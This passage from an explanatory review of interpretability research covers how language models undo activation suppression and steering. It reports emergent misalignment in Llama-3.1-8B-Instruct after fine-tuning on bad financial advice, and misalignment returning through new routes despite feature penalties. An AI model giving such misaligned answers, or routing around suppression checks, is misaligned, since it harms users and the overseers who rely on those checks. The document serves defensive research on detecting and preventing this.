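For each later direction $r$ (a neuron or a similar unit), they measured its contribution $E_r$ to the correct answer at several doses. Their law is a straight line:

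$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

The constant $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the main neuron. A direction is a *counterweight* if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning it opposes the main neuron's signal, and a *relay* if its slope is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

Suppose the main neuron adds $4\lambda$ to the preference for the correct answer, and a later neuron has $\mathrm{own} = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1.5$:

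| Dose | Main neuron | Later neuron | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 (signal removed) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −4 | 2 | −2 |

Removing the signal lowers the total by 2.5 instead of 4. A researcher who compared only the first two rows would see the later neuron's effect on the answer change from negative to positive, and might conclude that the neuron had switched on as a backup. Testing more doses shows that it responds at the same rate throughout.

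Of 81 later directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at 0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9 per cent of each direction's range. A straight line therefore describes the response well, though another smooth curve might too. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of picking the right name, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

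The high share of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose output vectors promoted or suppressed words like "true" and "wrong", and tested all four larger models on the same task, which had a one-word answer. We don't know whether toxicity or sycophancy has counterweights. If either does, suppressing the main source of the behaviour would also weaken the counterweights that had been holding it back.

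The same framework shows why setting a neuron to zero may not be neutral. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, twice as far from neutral as the false partner's own value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. Zeroing this neuron therefore pushes the model towards "false" on both. Replacing the activation with its average over both kinds of statement avoids this for a typical pair, but Haider and colleagues found that averages could do more damage than zeros. The law holds only for doses between −1 and 1. Beyond that the response levels off, so the law can't predict the effect of very strong suppression.

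*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found that Pythia-410M compensated in two ways for the loss of retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text. As the researchers removed ten of these heads one at a time, backup heads responded more strongly, and heads that suppress copying weakened almost to zero. When they removed the retrieval heads' contribution only from the inputs of selected later heads, the backup heads hardly responded, so their response must depend on more than the loss of this direct input. Blocking one connection to a backup head may therefore not be enough to prevent compensation.

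### Steering that fades

The effect of steering can also fade in later layers. *Stories in Space* used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate how happy or sad a story was, and tried to raise the ratings, rather than suppress a behaviour, by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream. When the researchers steered at one layer, probes detected the change there, but it disappeared within a few layers and the ratings didn't move. When they steered at layers 7 to 14, the effect lasted to the output. *Stories in Space* attributes the fading to self-repair.

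Other explanations are possible. Later layers may represent happiness in another direction, which a probe at those layers would read instead. The wider range may also have worked partly because steering at eight layers applies a larger total push than steering at one.

The choice of direction mattered. In the same model, a direction computed as a difference of averages worked at a single layer. It affected unintended emotions less than the probe directions did, although its largest effect on the intended emotion was also smaller. This suggests that later layers do not correct every disturbance. If an intervention's effect fades in later layers, it is therefore sensible to try a difference of averages before intervening at more layers.

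### Recovery partway through a response

A model can also recover by correcting the text it has already written. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested five models by asking them to explain practical topics while adding an SAE feature for something unrelated. When asked how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions was added, Llama-3.3-70B began by discussing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. An automatic judge gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

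Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in 3.8 per cent of its steered responses, compared with under 1 per cent for each of the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they would exclude a response that drifted back to the subject without comment.

Much of this recovery seems to come from the model processing text it has already generated. The researchers took off-topic openings from steered responses and had the same model continue them without steering. The model restarted its answer in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and about 95 per cent of the restarts improved it. With steering on, it restarted in 2 to 3 per cent of comparable cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer.

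But on-topic text doesn't fully explain what happens after a restart. With steering still on, the model's continuations scored an average of 8.7 for relevance with no preceding text and 30.4 after an on-topic passage written without steering. Text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5. The wording of the correction may help, or other parts of the network may be involved. Setting 26 SAE features associated with self-correction to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random features did not lower it.

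The choice of layers probably makes resistance look more common than it is. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the researchers tested layers 22 and 34 and kept layer 22 because it produced more resistance. For Llama-3.3-70B, they chose layer 33 over layer 50 after seeing clearer examples at layer 33. They suggest that steering earlier leaves the model more layers to correct the disturbance. If so, depth may explain part of the difference between models, since they steered the 70-billion-parameter model at a relative depth of 0.41 and the others at 0.48 to 0.62.

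These experiments show that the beginning of a response can be a poor guide to the rest. They pushed models towards irrelevant subjects, though, so they don't show that a model would resist losing an unwanted behaviour. A prompt telling Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic raised the rate of successful restarts from 3.8 to 14.8 per cent. Tests of a steered model should therefore use complete responses and include the kinds of instructions the model will receive in practice.

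### A silent output with the signal still inside

In all these cases the weights stay the same. Training can also restore a suppressed behaviour, and this is easier to understand in a network small enough to trace completely. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, trained an autoencoder that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They then trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the other 15. In their main experiment, the compressed representation encoded B and another feature, A, in opposite directions along the same line, so removing that line would have removed both.

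The network's output for B is $\max(0,\, s+b)$, where $s$ is a score computed from the compressed input and $b$ is a constant. Suppose $s$ is 0.8 when only B is present, 0 when neither A nor B is present, and −0.8 when only A is present. If training lowers $b$ from 0 to −1, the output is zero in all three cases. The score still distinguishes them, and resetting $b$ to 0 restores the output of 0.8 when only B is present.

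The real networks behaved in much the same way when the researchers kept the compression step fixed. Restoring the one constant partly recovered B, raising the average AUROC for detecting it from 0.505 to 0.815 across 100 networks. At a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the restored output detected 35.5 per cent of the cases where B was present.

A larger output does not by itself show recovery. Samanta and colleagues also tried replacing the clipped output with the absolute value of $s+b$. In the example above, this gives 0.2 when B is present, 1 when neither feature is present and 1.8 when A is present, so the wrong feature produces the largest output. In the real networks, the AUROC fell to 0.159.

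When training could also change the compression step, restoring the constant no longer helped. A linear probe's AUROC for B was 0.511, close to chance, but a more flexible classifier reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, so some information had survived in a form the linear probe couldn't detect. Adding a little noise to the compressed numbers was enough to reduce the flexible classifier to chance too.

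Changing weights only in the late layers of a language model resembles the case with a fixed compression step, because the earlier layers still compute what they did before. Late-layer changes are therefore risky when the aim is to remove information, not just stop the model from expressing it. The autoencoder is far simpler than a language model, so it illustrates the mechanism without showing how common it is. However, researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning appeared to have removed from language models.

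### Preventing misalignment at layer 20

*BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a behaviour can return through training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The model learned to give bad advice, as intended, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of unrelated test prompts, compared with none before. They wanted to prevent this emergent misalignment while letting the model learn the narrow task.

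They looked for SAE features at layer 20 of 32 that control the misalignment, in three steps:

1. Compare the original model with a misaligned one on 44 prompts. Keep the 250 features whose average activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most.
2. Apply an *induce-and-repair* test. Push each feature in the original model the way fine-tuning had moved it, and see whether misalignment rises. Then push it the opposite way in the misaligned model, and see whether misalignment falls.
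3. For the best features, find the strongest push that leaves no more than 10 per cent of responses incoherent, and rank the features by their effect at that strength.

For example, a feature passes both parts of the test if it raises misalignment from 0 to 15 per cent in the original model and lowers it from 40 to 25 per cent in the misaligned one. For their main experiments, Ustaomeroglu and Qu required some effect in both directions but ranked the features only by how much they lowered misalignment in the misaligned model. This suits suppression better than adding the two effects, which could favour a feature that mostly causes misalignment when strengthened.

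They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on changes to them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\in K^+}\max(0,\,z_k-z_k^{\text{orig}})^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\max(0,\,z_k^{\text{orig}}-z_k)^2\Big].$$

Here $z_k$ is a feature's activation in the model being trained, $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same text, and $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. $K^+$ contains the features that rise with misalignment, and $K^-$ contains those that fall. If a feature in $K^+$ normally has an activation of 2, raising it to 3.5 adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the penalty, while lowering it to 1 adds nothing.

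When every layer could change during training, a strong penalty reduced misalignment from 40 to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of responses became incoherent. The penalty acts at layer 20, so its gradient can't reach the later layers. Those layers learn only from the financial advice and may change in ways that bypass the restriction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu therefore froze layers 21 to 32. Misalignment then fell from 38 to 3 per cent as they increased the penalty, incoherence stayed close to its starting level, and the model still learned the narrow task.

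The 38 per cent figure comes from training with the later layers frozen and no penalty, so freezing alone did almost nothing to prevent misalignment. But it did reduce the number of incoherent responses that a strong penalty caused.

The choice of features also mattered. Penalising 20 random features had no effect, and penalising the 20 that had changed most, without using the induce-and-repair test to select them, helped only partly. The evidence on the choice of layer is weaker. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the procedure at the final layer and found much less suppression, but the SAE for that layer came from the base version of Llama, not the instruction-tuned one. They also compared only layer 20 and the final layer this way, so another layer may work better than layer 20.

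### How the misalignment came back

All those results come from one pass through the training data. When training continued, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One model trained for two passes with a moderate penalty gave misaligned answers to about 32 per cent of the test prompts. The penalty term stayed near zero throughout, so the model hadn't reactivated the 20 features.

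Misalignment also returned when Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, so the behaviour can come back without changes to the later layers.

They then patched activations from the original model into the model that had relapsed. When they patched only the prompt's tokens, patches before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than patches after it. In a separate test, they replaced the activation at layer 20 for each new token as the model wrote its response. This eliminated misalignment, even though the later layers kept their new weights. No responses were incoherent, and 2 per cent were refusals.

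Both results suggest new routes at or before layer 20. The patch during writing is the less specific of the two, because it replaces everything the stream holds for that token, much like the late patches in the sycophancy experiments. It shows that the changed later layers couldn't produce the misalignment by themselves, but not which earlier layer was responsible.

A new search at layer 20 of the relapsed model found other features that could induce and repair misalignment. Their combined effect averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original 20 features. Penalising a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment lower throughout longer training. Some of that improvement may come from the size of the set, since penalising more features generally reduced misalignment.

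The SAE still reconstructed the activations at layer 20 well, which makes it less likely that its features had changed meaning. Most likely, the 20 features covered only some of the directions that can carry misalignment, and the model learned to use others during longer training. The penalty also works only while it is part of the training, so it does not protect a model that someone later fine-tunes without it.

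### Checking whether a behaviour has returned

A suppression method can pass its first test and fail in any of these ways, so it needs checks inside the network as well as at the output. The cheapest is to follow the change through the later layers. Run the same text with and without suppression at layer $l$, and compute for each later layer $k$

$$R_k = \frac{(h_k^{\text{normal}} - h_k^{\text{suppressed}})\cdot\hat v}{(h_l^{\text{normal}} - h_l^{\text{suppressed}})\cdot\hat v},$$

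where $\hat v$ is the direction of the behaviour at layer $l$. This is the share of the original change that remains. If later layers don't respond to the suppression, $R_k$ stays at 1. If it falls to 0.3, they have cancelled 70 per cent of it.

A behaviour can return even when $R_k$ stays at 1, as in the two-block toy model, so it is worth training new probes on the suppressed model's activations at several layers after the intervention. If the probes perform near chance just after the intervention but much better at later layers, the information has been restored, perhaps from earlier tokens or from copies in other directions.

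As the autoencoder showed, a linear probe can fail even when the information is still there, so a more flexible classifier is a useful second test. A probe can also succeed when the suppression has worked. A model has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, so a probe for harmfulness should still work on a model that refuses reliably.

Patching can then show which later layers are responsible, by resetting the output of one later attention layer or MLP in the suppressed run to its value from the normal run. If the behaviour becomes weaker, that component's response was restoring it. In the invented Hydra example, resetting the later attention layer from 2.2 to 1.0 would lower the final score from 1.8 to 0.6. Patching one component's output is better than patching the whole residual stream.

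If the behaviour returned after training, a copy of the model saved before it returned can be the source for patching. The earliest layer at which patching removes the behaviour gives a first estimate of how early in the network the new route has formed.

The last check is to fine-tune the suppressed model and test it again. One run should use ordinary, unrelated data, and another a small amount of data that shows the behaviour. The second run will usually bring the behaviour back eventually, so testers should measure how much training that takes, as in the retraining test by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues. The best comparison is a model that never learned the behaviour, if one exists. The model should be tested at several points during fine-tuning, because the misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* seemed to be under control after one pass through the data. The tests should also include prompts that ought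 not to trigger the behaviour, since a general rise in odd responses could be mistaken for its return.

If later layers restore the behaviour within a run, the next thing to try is a weaker intervention at each layer in a range. If training brings the behaviour back, the feature search can be repeated on the relapsed model, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu did. Each repetition should be tested with longer training, because even the larger set of features may not cover every way the model can relearn the behaviour.
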